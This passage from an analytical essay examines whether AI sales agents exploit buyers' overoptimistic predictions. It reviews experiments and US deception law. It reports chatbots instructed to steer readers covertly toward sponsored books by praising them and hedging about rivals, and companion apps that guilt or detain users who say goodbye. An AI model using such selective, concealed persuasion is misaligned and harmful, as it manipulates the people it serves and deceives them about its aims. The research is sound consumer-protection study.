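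According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential view among philosophers is that manipulation is a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that he himself regards as inappropriate. The paper rejects this view but grants that it explains many standard cases. The view is hard to apply to a chatbot, which may have no opinion about which feelings are appropriate. One would have to ask whether the companion's designers consider a user's attachment to it inappropriate, and some of them may sincerely believe that the attachment is good for her. It is more practical to define manipulation by its effect, so that an agent manipulates a user if it gets her to choose by weakening or bypassing her judgment, whether or not she notices.

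Exploitation, unlike manipulation, need not involve any influence. Wertheimer and Zwolinski (2001), in *Exploitation*, define it as taking unfair advantage of someone. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, defines it as making use of a person by taking advantage of a vulnerability, and denies that this is wrong by definition. On either account, a seller can exploit a mistake he did not cause. If the fitness chatbot merely accepts an enthusiastic user's money, it has not manipulated her, but the company may still have exploited her.

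Philosophers also disagree about whether the unfairness lies in the terms of a deal or in how the parties reached it, according to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on exploitation. The price of the fitness plan may be fair for someone who trains all year, so an objection to the sale has to concern how the company picked its customer and what it knew about her.

### The case for calling it a wrong

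An argument that the seller wrongs the buyer can rest on five premises:

1. The buyer overestimates the satisfaction that the product will give her.
2. The seller knows this or ought to know it.
3. The seller's conduct makes her mistake larger, or selects people who are making it.
4. The purchase leaves her worse off.
5. She could not readily have corrected the mistake herself.

If all five premises hold, the seller has gained at her expense from an error that he could see and she couldn't. This is narrower than exploitation in general, which can include deals that benefit both sides. It is deliberately narrow because ordinary commerce is full of harmless disappointment. Booksellers surely know that many of the novels they sell go unfinished, but a bookshop that offers the same novels at the same prices to everyone does not meet the third premise.

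**The buyer's mistake.** Someone who buys an annual plan on January 2 may enjoy a hopeful evening that is worth something even if she never trains. In the dealer model, the customer's excitement is also a real pleasure, and the $26.36 at which people should buy already includes its full value. Her mistake is only what she expects beyond that. The fitness customer could perhaps have enjoyed the same hopeful evening by paying for a single month. If she would still have paid $240 after seeing the five-week forecast, though, the first premise fails. This is hard to test because seeing the forecast might spoil her hope.

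Sales talk can also increase later enjoyment, as the cartoon experiment suggested. Loewenstein and colleagues concede that hype could increase enjoyment so much that customers as a group gain, despite the higher price and the additional mistaken purchases. They don't gain in the $300 example. Without hype, the dealer's most profitable price would be about $241, so customers who would have bought anyway pay $59 more for excitement that is worth $36 to them. Unbiased customers would pay only $18 more for the same excitement and would benefit. Whether enthusiastic sales talk is good for buyers therefore depends on how much of the excitement they mistake for something permanent.

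**The seller's knowledge.** A company could say that its agent learned what sells and that nobody there knew customers were making mistakes. The fitness company can't say this, because it has a forecast. Its better defense is that the forecast describes people like her and may be wrong about her. That defense weakens as the forecast becomes more accurate, and it sounds strange from a company that uses the same forecast to plan its revenue. For a seller without a forecast, much depends on what "ought to know" requires. A company that holds usage records could check how its agent's customers fare, so choosing not to look is a poor excuse. Bar-Gill and colleagues suggest that tools for revealing how an algorithm works could help prove the seller's state of mind when a law requires it.

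The seller's conduct is the weakest part of the fitness plan as an example of wrongdoing. The user arrived excited, and every shop sells to people who are interested. If the agent would have offered a calm user the same plan in the same words, the company merely benefited from her mood. The company is exploiting users' mistakes if the agent waits for signs of a resolution before it mentions the annual plan, or if it mainly offers that plan to people who are likely to quit and a monthly one to those who are likely to stay. It is impossible to tell from a single transcript whether the agent does either.

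The other two cases meet the premise more easily. The companion promises closeness just as the user is about to leave. The shopping assistant praises one product and casts doubt on the others, which raises the buyer's predicted satisfaction with the first and lowers it for the rest. If the products justify the praise and the doubts, however, the assistant may be correcting her mistake rather than enlarging it.

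**The buyer's loss.** A buyer can have a satisfaction gap and still gain from the purchase. The dealer's customer who would get $28 a month from the product misjudges it as badly as the one who would get $20, but she is glad to have it. A regulator who counted satisfaction gaps would treat her as a victim too.

People also want things other than satisfaction from a purchase. Someone may pay for a year of training to commit herself, or because she wants to be a person who tries, and consider fifteen workouts worth the money. It seems best to treat low satisfaction as evidence of a loss and to ask the buyer whether she would buy it again, knowing how it went. Her answer can be unreliable, since people misremember both what they expected and how much they enjoyed it. It is more convincing when combined with usage records, and even more so if similar customers who received neutral advice chose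 differently.

**The chance to correct the mistake.** People use rules to guard against their own enthusiasm. Loewenstein and colleagues mention the advice never to shop on an empty stomach and suggest that a cautious person might refuse to buy a car on her first visit to a dealer. But they argue that someone can know about projection bias in general and still be unaware of it while it is affecting her. A rule against buying on the first visit is also little help with an AI agent that is always available and remembers the last conversation.

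Buyers may soon have assistants that work only for them and could ask, for example, how often they used their last gym membership. Bar-Gill and colleagues expect such assistants to reduce the harm but not eliminate it, because sellers will keep structural advantages over buyers. Refunds matter too. If cancelling the fitness plan in week six returned the money for the remaining weeks, the customer could correct most of her mistake, and the argument against the company would largely fail. But she gets back none of the $240 she has already paid if cancelling only prevents a renewal the following January.

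### Whether competition or the buyer should deal with it

Even if the premises hold, one can argue that the law should not intervene. The first reason economists tend to give is competition. Unlike the car dealer, who has no rivals, a fitness company has many. Bar-Gill notes that a rival may try to teach customers about a mistake that benefits its competitor. He adds that when sellers all inflate demand for their own products, the effects partly cancel out because people have limited budgets.

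Competition should lower prices, but it is less reliable at correcting mistakes, because a rival needs a way to profit from correcting them. A gym that charges by the visit could profit from telling people that they overestimate how often they will go. A company that sells its own annual plan could not, and a customer it talked out of buying might spend the money on something else. Most of the monthly gym members overpaid even though the same gym offered a better deal. Acemoglu and colleagues quote the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who argued in 1999 that if people err systematically, others will exploit their errors for gain. A seller who refuses to exploit them may lose business to competitors who do.

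Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2025), in *Consumer Misperceptions and Product Differentiation*, examine when sellers gain by encouraging a misperception and when they gain by correcting it. They find that overestimated benefits can cause significant losses as companies use AI to offer more varied products. Budgets don't solve the problem for individuals, who may spend no more in total but still buy the wrong things if sellers' exaggerations cancel out on average.

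The other objection is that regulation would be paternalistic, restricting people's choices for their own good. On this view, an adult is entitled to buy a plan she will probably abandon, and officials do not know her well enough to decide for her. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a study of 11,000 shopping websites, mentions the counterargument that some paternalism is acceptable because people do not always act in their own best interests. It also notes that it is hard to decide which kinds are acceptable.

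Much of the argument for regulation doesn't depend on officials knowing better than buyers what is good for them. A rule that forbids a companion chatbot to make offers as a lonely user says goodbye restricts the company, but the user can still buy the upgrade the next morning. Harm can also be judged by her own view of the purchase rather than an official's view of how people should spend their evenings. The objection that regulation is paternalistic has more force against a ban on annual gym plans, which are useful to people who train all year and to those who pay in advance to motivate themselves. A broad ban on personalized selling would also eliminate its benefits, and Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2026) themselves discuss the drawbacks of forbidding it in a response to critics of their book.

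Bar-Gill's milder proposal is to require sellers to tell each buyer how much she herself stands to gain from the product. The fitness company would have to share its five-week forecast, but she could still buy the plan. He also considers price caps that vary with the size of each person's mistake. A cap would protect even a buyer who ignored the forecast. But someone would have to decide what the plan was really worth to her, and she might reasonably resent that more than the $240.

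## What experiments show about conversational sales agents

Researchers have good evidence that a chatbot can change what people choose. They know much less about whether those people are later disappointed, because finding out requires following up with buyers after they have used the product.

### Steering readers toward a sponsored book

The experiment closest to an ordinary purchase is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose one to receive after the study. The catalog held 5,495 titles from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, at an average price of $7.40. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books it showed and marked them as sponsored.

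Participants got one of five kinds of help. One group used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. Another used a chatbot that showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the other three groups, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade participants to take a sponsored book. One of these groups got no disclosure, and another got "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning. In the last group, the researchers also told the chatbot to hide what it was doing. They divided each chat group among five leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family.

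| Kind of help | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any steering | Identified promoted books | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasion with labels and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
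| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the search engine's placement had almost no effect. Replacing search with a neutral chatbot also made little difference. The share of sponsored choices more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade, and the five models did not differ detectably in how well they persuaded.

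Most participants did not realize that the chatbot was steering them. The researchers asked whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, which books the chatbot had favored. The "identified" column gives the average share of a participant's answers that were correct, counting people who noticed nothing as zero. In the undisclosed persuasion group, the few who did notice were right about 80% of the time, so the difficulty was in suspecting the chatbot at all.

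The researchers also compared how the models described sponsored and unsponsored books in the same conversation. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books, and remarks tying a book to the reader's own tastes were 65 points more common. Outright false praise was rare, with a gap of 3 points. The models also added caveats and warnings about the unsponsored books, or described them flatly in a line or two. On average, sponsored books got 67 more words than unsponsored ones.

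Hedging about rival books was the best predictor of readers choosing the sponsored one. With other tactics held equal, readers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book when the model hedged about every rival and never about the sponsored book than when it treated them alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions of rivals and 12 for personal remarks. These are associations, because the models chose their own tactics, and some readers may have both prompted more hedging and been easier to sway. Gushing praise didn't predict readers' choices, probably because nearly every sponsored book received it.

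This is relevant to the sponsored recommendation, in which the assistant also raises doubts about rival products. Most of what the models did was also hard to call false. A warning that a novel starts slowly may be true, and a dull description of a good book contains no claim to disprove.

### Why the labels did so little

The labels and the warning lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error allows for a reduction of up to about 15 points, so labels may still help. The two groups also took part a few weeks apart, which weakens the comparison. Even a 15-point reduction would have left the chatbot far more effective than neutral placement.

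Of the people who saw the labels, 60% still reported no steering, even though the researchers had told them in advance that the chatbot would promote some products. The researchers suspect that people noticed which books were sponsored but didn't connect this to the chatbot's arguments. The models used nearly the same tactics with the labels as without them, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

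A disclosure may work better if it explains what the chatbot is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without any disclosure, it moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent "AI-generated" label made no practical difference (13.1 points), and almost everyone knew they were talking to an AI anyway. In another group, which saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal, views moved by only 6.3 points.

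The political result may not carry over to shopping assistants that display their sales instructions. The book buyers had already been told that the chatbot would promote certain products, and most of them chose those products anyway. They knew its purpose but had not seen its method. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the purpose, the method and the concealment together, so their experiment can't show which of these made people resist. They also note that the effect might fade once people get used to such notices, as shoppers may have done with the word "Sponsored".

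### Buyers who stood by their choice

The book buyers' later choices support a more favorable view of sales agents. After choosing a book, each participant could keep it or take $1 instead. In the persuaded group, 37.6% kept the book, compared with 33.1% of those who had used search, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. If the chatbot had merely worn people down, the persuaded group should have taken the dollar more often than the search group.

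The researchers then revealed which books had sponsors and what the chatbot had been trying to do, and offered the choice again. About one in six people in the persuasion groups who had kept the book now gave it up (73 of roughly 460), compared with 10 of 133 in the search group. The share of each persuasion group keeping the book fell by about 5 points, a small drop for people who had just learned that a machine had manipulated them. Some of those who gave the book up may have been annoyed at the chatbot rather than less interested in the book.

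The persuaded readers' choice to keep their books rather than take a dollar is reasonable evidence that they wanted the books, but it doesn't show that they would enjoy them. They chose the books and decided to keep them within minutes of the conversation, before reading a page, so their decisions reflect how satisfied they expected to be. A buyer would also prefer the book to a dollar if a sales agent had inflated her expectations.

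The survey answers offer some evidence against such inflation. Persuasion changed which book people took, but it did not make them detectably more optimistic about it. Participants rated, on five-point scales, how confident they were that the book suited them and how likely they were to read it within a month. The persuaded group averaged 3.79 for fit and 4.29 for reading, and the search group averaged 3.85 and 4.25.

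The models' tactics may explain why. If the chatbot talks a reader out of a better book, she can still enjoy the one she takes home as much as she expected, so she has no satisfaction gap to notice. Her loss is the extra enjoyment the other book would have given her. Measuring only how people feel about their purchases would miss this loss.

The design also limited how much steering could harm participants. For each request, the software retrieved the five best-matching books and randomly marked one as sponsored. All the candidates came from a list of well-liked books, so the sponsored one was on average as suitable as the others. Outside the experiment, sellers choose which products to promote. Some pay for promotion because their product has a high margin or sells badly without help, as with the flight at twice the price in the earlier test. Others pay because they have identified customers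 their product suits, and those buyers may do better than they would with a random book. The experiment can't show which kind of seller is more common.

The researchers also never learned whether participants would have read the books. After collecting the data, they discovered that they could not deliver the books, so they paid each participant the retail price instead. Participants also risked very little, since they gave up only a dollar by keeping a book. Someone deciding on a $240 plan would probably think harder, but would also lose more from a bad decision.

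### Companion apps that object to goodbyes

The companion upgrade depends on timing, and there is evidence that companion apps already take advantage of the moment when users say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that people said goodbye to chatbots in 11% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of the longest ones. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to say they are leaving, and the software can easily detect it.

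The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and said goodbye. The researchers counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss or ignored the goodbye. PolyBuzz replied this way 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. The average for these five is 37.4%, although the overall figure in the paper's abstract is 43%. The sixth app, Flourish, never replied this way. It is a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time.

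That contrast suggests the behavior is avoidable, but six apps are too few to show that the business model causes it. The apps may also have changed since 2025. Some replies could come from models that learned to imitate clingy characters without anyone at the company asking for it.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of such replies by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies modeled on those from the apps. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes, without knowing they would be paid for the extra time. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar goodbye in an imaginary app and rated their intention to stop using it on a scale from 0 to 100.

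| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to leave the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Refusal to let the user go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea not to be abandoned | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

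Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time or messages in any group. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Anger helped explain why people wrote more, but not why they stayed longer, which fits the short, irritated answers some sent. Participants reported these feelings after the chat, so this part of the analysis is weaker than the comparison of the replies.

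Many people kept replying out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in over 40% they answered courteously, sometimes reassuring the chatbot. Many people seem to find it more awkward to leave a chatbot that has just spoken to them than to leave a web page.

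The last column of the table bears on whether users can discipline companies by leaving. Coercion and neediness raised people's intention to leave. The hint did not, although it kept people longest and they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The companion upgrade resembles the hint because it offers something good to a user who is about to leave. If real customers react the same way, a company that makes such offers will lose few of them.

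None of these replies asked for money, and nobody has shown that a user who stays another minute is more likely to pay $20 a month. The participants were also ordinary adults meeting Jessie for the first time, rather than lonely people with months of attachment. A follow-up with 1,160 people found that the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't require a long acquaintance, but we can infer little from this about how a relationship would change the result. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI companions relieved loneliness, so a promise of closeness could turn out to be partly true, which would help the company's case.

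### Open and covert persuasion outside commerce

Political experiments are less similar to a purchase, but some are larger and longer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions on policy by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. In a different test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. A donation is closer to a purchase than an opinion is, though donors don't receive a product that could disappoint them.

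The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much text it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. This is partly reassuring for sales agents, because more information can help a buyer. But the book experiment shows how an agent can provide information selectively, writing at length about one product and almost nothing about the others.

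Researchers arranged all of these conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using an assistant for their own purposes. They built a general chatbot, and 3,160 people used it for twelve weeks. During the last eight, one group's version covertly argued against the user's position on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

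The covert version mainly lacked opportunities to persuade. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the group never had a conversation that touched on basic income. Covert persuasion can work if something brings up the subject. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, and a version with similar covert instructions shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

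Someone who asks an assistant for headphones has already brought up shopping, while the political chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up. The eight-week result therefore offers little reassurance about sponsored recommendations. It is more relevant to a general assistant that tries to slip products into conversations about other things. The fitness and companion chatbots fall somewhere between, since their users didn't come to buy anything but are already talking about exercise or closeness.

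Concealment also makes the chatbot less persuasive. In the book experiment, the chatbot that hid its intentions persuaded 40.7% of people, compared with 61.2% without concealment, largely because it toned down its personal remarks and was less dismissive of rivals. But it still persuaded many more people than neutral placement did, and 85% of people noticed nothing. A company that wanted to avoid complaints might accept the lower sales.

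### After the sale

Records from real shops suggest that AI sales help need not leave customers unhappy. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes experiments at a large online retailer. In September and October 2023, some customers who had questions about a product got an AI chatbot, while others got an automatic message that no help was available. Sales were 16.3% higher with the chatbot. More people bought, but they spent no more per order.

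The researchers tracked returns for a year and checked customer ratings. Neither got worse, and the share of positive ratings rose by 4.5%, though the increase was only marginally significant. Presumably many customers had asked whether a product would fit or work, got an answer and bought it with good reason. This study of real customers spending their own money is the strongest evidence that a sales agent can raise sales without producing regret.

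The study is still limited evidence about satisfaction gaps. Nobody asked the customers what they expected, and the average order was about $27, so many disappointed buyers would not bother to send a product back across a border. Only some buyers leave ratings. Fang and colleagues could not see the conversations, so they can't tell how hard the chatbot pushed customers to buy, and a 2023 system was probably less persuasive than today's. The chatbot's effect also looks larger because it was compared with no help at all. Compared with human agents alone, a combination of AI and human help raised spending by 11.5%, which was again marginally significant. One of the researchers worked for the retailer at the time, and two others consulted for it.

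Across the retailer's AI tools, newer and less active customers responded most. The researchers interpret this as help reaching the people who needed it. But these customers may also be the least able to judge a recommendation, and sales figures would look the same whether the tools helped them or led them to buy things that suited them poorly.

Conversation logs can't supply the missing evidence, because they usually end before the user makes a decision. In 49 of the 67 purchase conversations that Tannenbaum examined, the user wrote nothing more about the purchase after getting advice. In the other 18, users asked about prices, locations or cancellation terms. One of them rejected the suggested hotels as too expensive and too far away, but did not say that the trip was cancelled.

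Surveys give an impression of larger effects because they add up many conversations. Tannenbaum illustrates this with a formula. If each of m conversations has the same independent chance q of leading to a purchase, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)^m

If each such conversation has a 5% chance of leading to a purchase, someone who has had 17 of them has a 58% chance of having bought something on a chatbot's advice. That is about the share in the July 2026 poll, so the poll is consistent with individual conversations that rarely lead to a sale.

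No published study appears to have measured how satisfied people expect to be when they make an AI-assisted purchase and then how satisfied the same people are after using the product. The book experiment recorded only expected satisfaction, and the retailer's records begin after the purchase. A study would need both measurements, along with a comparison group that dealt with a neutral agent.

The claim that sales agents exploit forecasting errors is an inference from separate evidence that people overestimate how much they will use and enjoy things and that chatbots can change what people choose. The inference is plausible, especially for an agent that knows a customer's history and has learned from thousands of sales, but it could be wrong for many products. An agent that steers people among equally good books does them little harm, and one that answers a question nobody else would have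 answered may leave them better off.

The evidence is also much stronger for some of the three test cases than for others. Researchers have observed people changing their choices under conditions almost identical to those of the sponsored recommendation. For the companion upgrade, they have shown that a well-timed reply delays a user's exit, but not that it sells her a subscription. For the fitness plan, no published experiment has directly tested whether an agent sells more annual plans by waiting until customers resolve to get fit, or whether customers won that way give up sooner than others.

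## Deception, and sales talk that is true

The chatbots in the book experiment mostly persuaded people without saying anything false. US law on deception can still apply to some true sales talk, because it covers what a seller leads people to believe as well as what the seller says.

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress now known as the Deception Statement. A company breaks the law if its representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect her choice. The FTC does not have to prove that the company fooled anyone, and it is enough if a significant minority of reasonable consumers would be misled.

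A literally true claim can still be deceptive, because the FTC judges the net impression. On Listerine's label, a claim that the mouthwash killed germs "by millions on contact" came just before a line recommending it for colds and sore throats. The FTC found that the two together implied that Listerine could prevent or cure colds. When an implied claim is less obvious, the agency needs evidence of how consumers understood it, such as a survey. It also considers the whole course of dealing, which for an AI sales agent could mean months of conversation.

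Companies need a reasonable basis for any objective claim, since people assume an advertiser has grounds for what it asserts. They have more freedom with puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. But the FTC rejected a puffery defense from a company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase added credibility to its other inflated claims.

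The FTC takes people's preferences as given and treats them as injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception, regardless of how satisfied they are later. A seller who tricks a reader into choosing a book has therefore deceived her even if she loves it. Profiting from her wrong prediction of how much she will enjoy a book is not deception if the seller does not mislead her.

### When "you will love this" becomes a factual claim

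A fitness company that puts "You'll love it!" on a banner is puffing. Everyone sees the same words, and no reader thinks the company has looked into her tastes. The FTC also generally leaves alone subjective claims, such as claims about how something tastes or feels.

Suppose the company's agent tells a user, "I've looked at your last three months of workouts, and you'll still be training in June." She has good reason to take this seriously, because the agent cites evidence about her and makes a prediction that anyone could check. Under the Deception Statement, a claim phrased as an opinion is deceptive if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it, if it misrepresents its basis, or if a reasonable listener would hear it as a statement of fact. The FTC generally treats expert opinions as factual, and a company with records of thousands of customers can easily seem like an expert on who keeps training.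 The company would therefore need data showing that customers like her usually keep training until June. The message would also be misleading if the agent had never looked at her workouts, even if she trained all year.

The law doesn't specify how likely a prediction about one person must be before a company can make it. If 70% of similar customers are still training in June, telling a customer "you'll probably still be training" is fair, but "you will" claims too much. A promise that she will love the plan is harder to test than a promise that she will use it, unless the company collects ratings.

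If the agent in the fitness plan promised the buyer that she would still be training in June, the promise would contradict the company's own five-week forecast, and the FTC would have a strong case. The agent's lack of access to the forecast wouldn't help the company, because deception does not require intent and the company would still lack a basis for the promise.

An AI sales agent can reduce the risk of a deception claim by making no predictions. It can say "Imagine how you'll feel in June" without claiming that the buyer will keep going until then. The pitch can still work because a buyer with projection bias makes the overoptimistic prediction herself. The FTC could argue that the agent implied the prediction, but it would probably need evidence that reasonable users understand the words that way.

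### What a company's own tests can prove

The FTC's case against Credit Karma shows how regulators can use a company's records to settle such arguments. Credit Karma told users that they were "pre-approved" for credit cards and loans, or had 90% odds of approval. In a 2022 complaint, the FTC alleged that for many of the "pre-approved" offers, lenders had turned down almost a third of applicants. Credit Karma disputed the allegations but settled for $3 million.

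The company had also tested different wordings on its users. According to the complaint, people were more likely to click on an offer that said they were "pre-approved" than on one that said they had "excellent" odds. The tests showed that the wording was material, because it changed what people did. The FTC inferred separately, from the lenders' refusals, that the claim was false.

A company that trains a sales agent on its own results will produce a lot of similar evidence. If it finds that "you'll stick with this one" sells more annual plans than a neutral description does, it can hardly argue that customers ignore the phrase. An investigator would need the usage records to show that the phrase is also misleading. If a pitch makes no claim, proof that it works shows only that it persuades people, which is legal.

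### Silence about the forecast

The fitness chatbot in the test case makes no prediction, so any deception would have to come from what the company leaves out. The FTC considers an omission deceptive if the missing information was needed to keep a claim, a practice or a reasonable belief from being misleading. It does not consider an omission deceptive merely because consumers would have benefited from the information.

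The buyer's best precedent is *Peacock Buick*, in which the FTC held that a dealer could mislead buyers by selling late-model used cars at close to list price without revealing unusual earlier uses. Some buyers would assume that nothing in a car's past had substantially reduced its value. Similarly, someone offered an annual plan by a company that knows her history might assume that the company expects her to use the plan. Materiality would then be easy to show, because the FTC presumes it when a seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the missing information to evaluate the product.

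But the car's history is a fact about the product, while the forecast is about the buyer, and many people know that gyms will sell a membership to anyone. The FTC once dismissed a complaint against sellers of unmarked crafts in Alaska because its lawyers had not shown that shoppers assumed Alaska Natives had made the crafts by hand. A case about predicted disuse could fail for the same reason without evidence of what buyers assumed.

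The deception argument is stronger if the agent gives advice. Suppose the company also sells a monthly plan for $30, and the agent calls the annual plan "the best value for you". The company forecasts that she will train for five weeks, which would cost her $60 on the monthly plan and $240 on the annual one, so by that forecast the advice is wrong. If the agent says only that the annual plan costs less per month, the statement is true, and the FTC would have to show that she reasonably took it as advice about her own situation.

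### Payment behind a recommendation

Hidden sponsorship is a much easier case. An advertisement that passes for independent advice misleads people about its source, and the FTC (2016) used the same 1983 test in its policy on deceptively formatted advertisements. Under the FTC's endorsement guides, advertisers should disclose payments that people would not expect and that would affect how much they trust a recommendation. In 2020 the FTC reached a $350,000 settlement with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU had described its rankings as objective, but the FTC alleged that companies could pay for higher positions. A shopping assistant that secretly ranked blenders by payment would be doing much the same.

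The sponsored recommendation carries a label, so the shopper knows that someone paid. But she may reasonably think that the manufacturer bought only a place on the list and that the assistant's comparison is honest. Companies encourage this belief when they promise to keep advertising separate from answers. If the payment also influenced what the assistant praised and questioned, the label leaves her with a false impression.

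The FTC does not automatically accept a disclosure as sufficient, especially when the seller's other conduct draws attention away from it. In the book experiment, most people who saw the labels still noticed no steering. The FTC could use such evidence to show that shoppers believe a labeled comparison is impartial, though testing the assistant in question would be better. A true criticism of a rival can also mislead by omission. If the assistant warns that one blender is loud but doesn't mention that the sponsored one is louder, the shopper will wrongly conclude that the sponsored one is quieter.

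### The FTC's proposal on steered answers

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy that could support such cases, although it was written for a different purpose. According to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers an AI system's output contrary to their reasonable expectations. The company can avoid this by making clear that the system prioritizes objectives other than those users requested or would expect. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) that the FTC is concerned with intentional steering, not errors caused by the technology's limits. An assistant that quietly favors manufacturers that pay for the preference seems to fit this description well.

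The FTC's main concern, however, was political bias. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the agency to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. When the FTC (2026) announced the proposal, it warned about undisclosed ideological objectives, criticized Colorado's AI law, and argued that federal law overrides such laws where they conflict with it. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) replied that only Congress could override state AI laws this way, and that a company does not deceive anyone by complying with them.

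Bilal Sayyed, a former director of the FTC's policy planning office, is a more sympathetic critic. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) agrees that people should know when a system pursues objectives materially different from those they expect. But he argues that the FTC mistook puffery, such as the slogan "Meet your thinking partner", for promises. The FTC also cited a finding that people accept over 90% of AI answers without checking them. Sayyed points out that this shows people rely on the answers, but doesn't show what they believe about how companies train the systems. He would limit the policy to cases where the FTC has evidence that people held a specific expectation and where the company's departure from it is material, whatever the hidden objective is.

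Three advocacy groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), they argue that designing a model involves editorial judgment and that no model is neutral. They say the same policy applied to newspapers would require them to print a government-approved disclaimer about their objectives. Keith Fentonmiller makes a similar argument in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), recalling that in 2004 the FTC refused to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced".

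These objections are much weaker against hidden sponsorship. Whether a manufacturer paid is a matter of fact, even though there may be no objectively best blender, just as there is no neutral model. The three groups accept that the FTC can police marketing claims about AI products, as in its action against DoNotPay for advertising a chatbot as a replacement for a lawyer. Sayyed's narrower version would cover an assistant that favors sponsors if surveys showed that shoppers expect impartial advice.

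Comments closed on July 31. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that the agency had not said whether or when it would issue a final policy, and none appears to have followed by early December. Even a final policy would not bind courts, so the older test still applies for now.

### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so the government can act against a deceptive sales agent without much constitutional difficulty. A law against true sales talk is another matter. The Supreme Court's main test comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about New York's ban on advertising that promoted the use of electricity. The Court asks four questions:

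1. Does the speech concern a lawful activity, and is it free of misleading claims? If not, the government may ban it.
2. Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Is the restriction no more extensive than necessary? Later decisions require a reasonable fit rather than the mildest possible rule.

New York lost on the last question. Saving energy was a substantial interest, but the ban also covered advertising for efficient uses of electricity.

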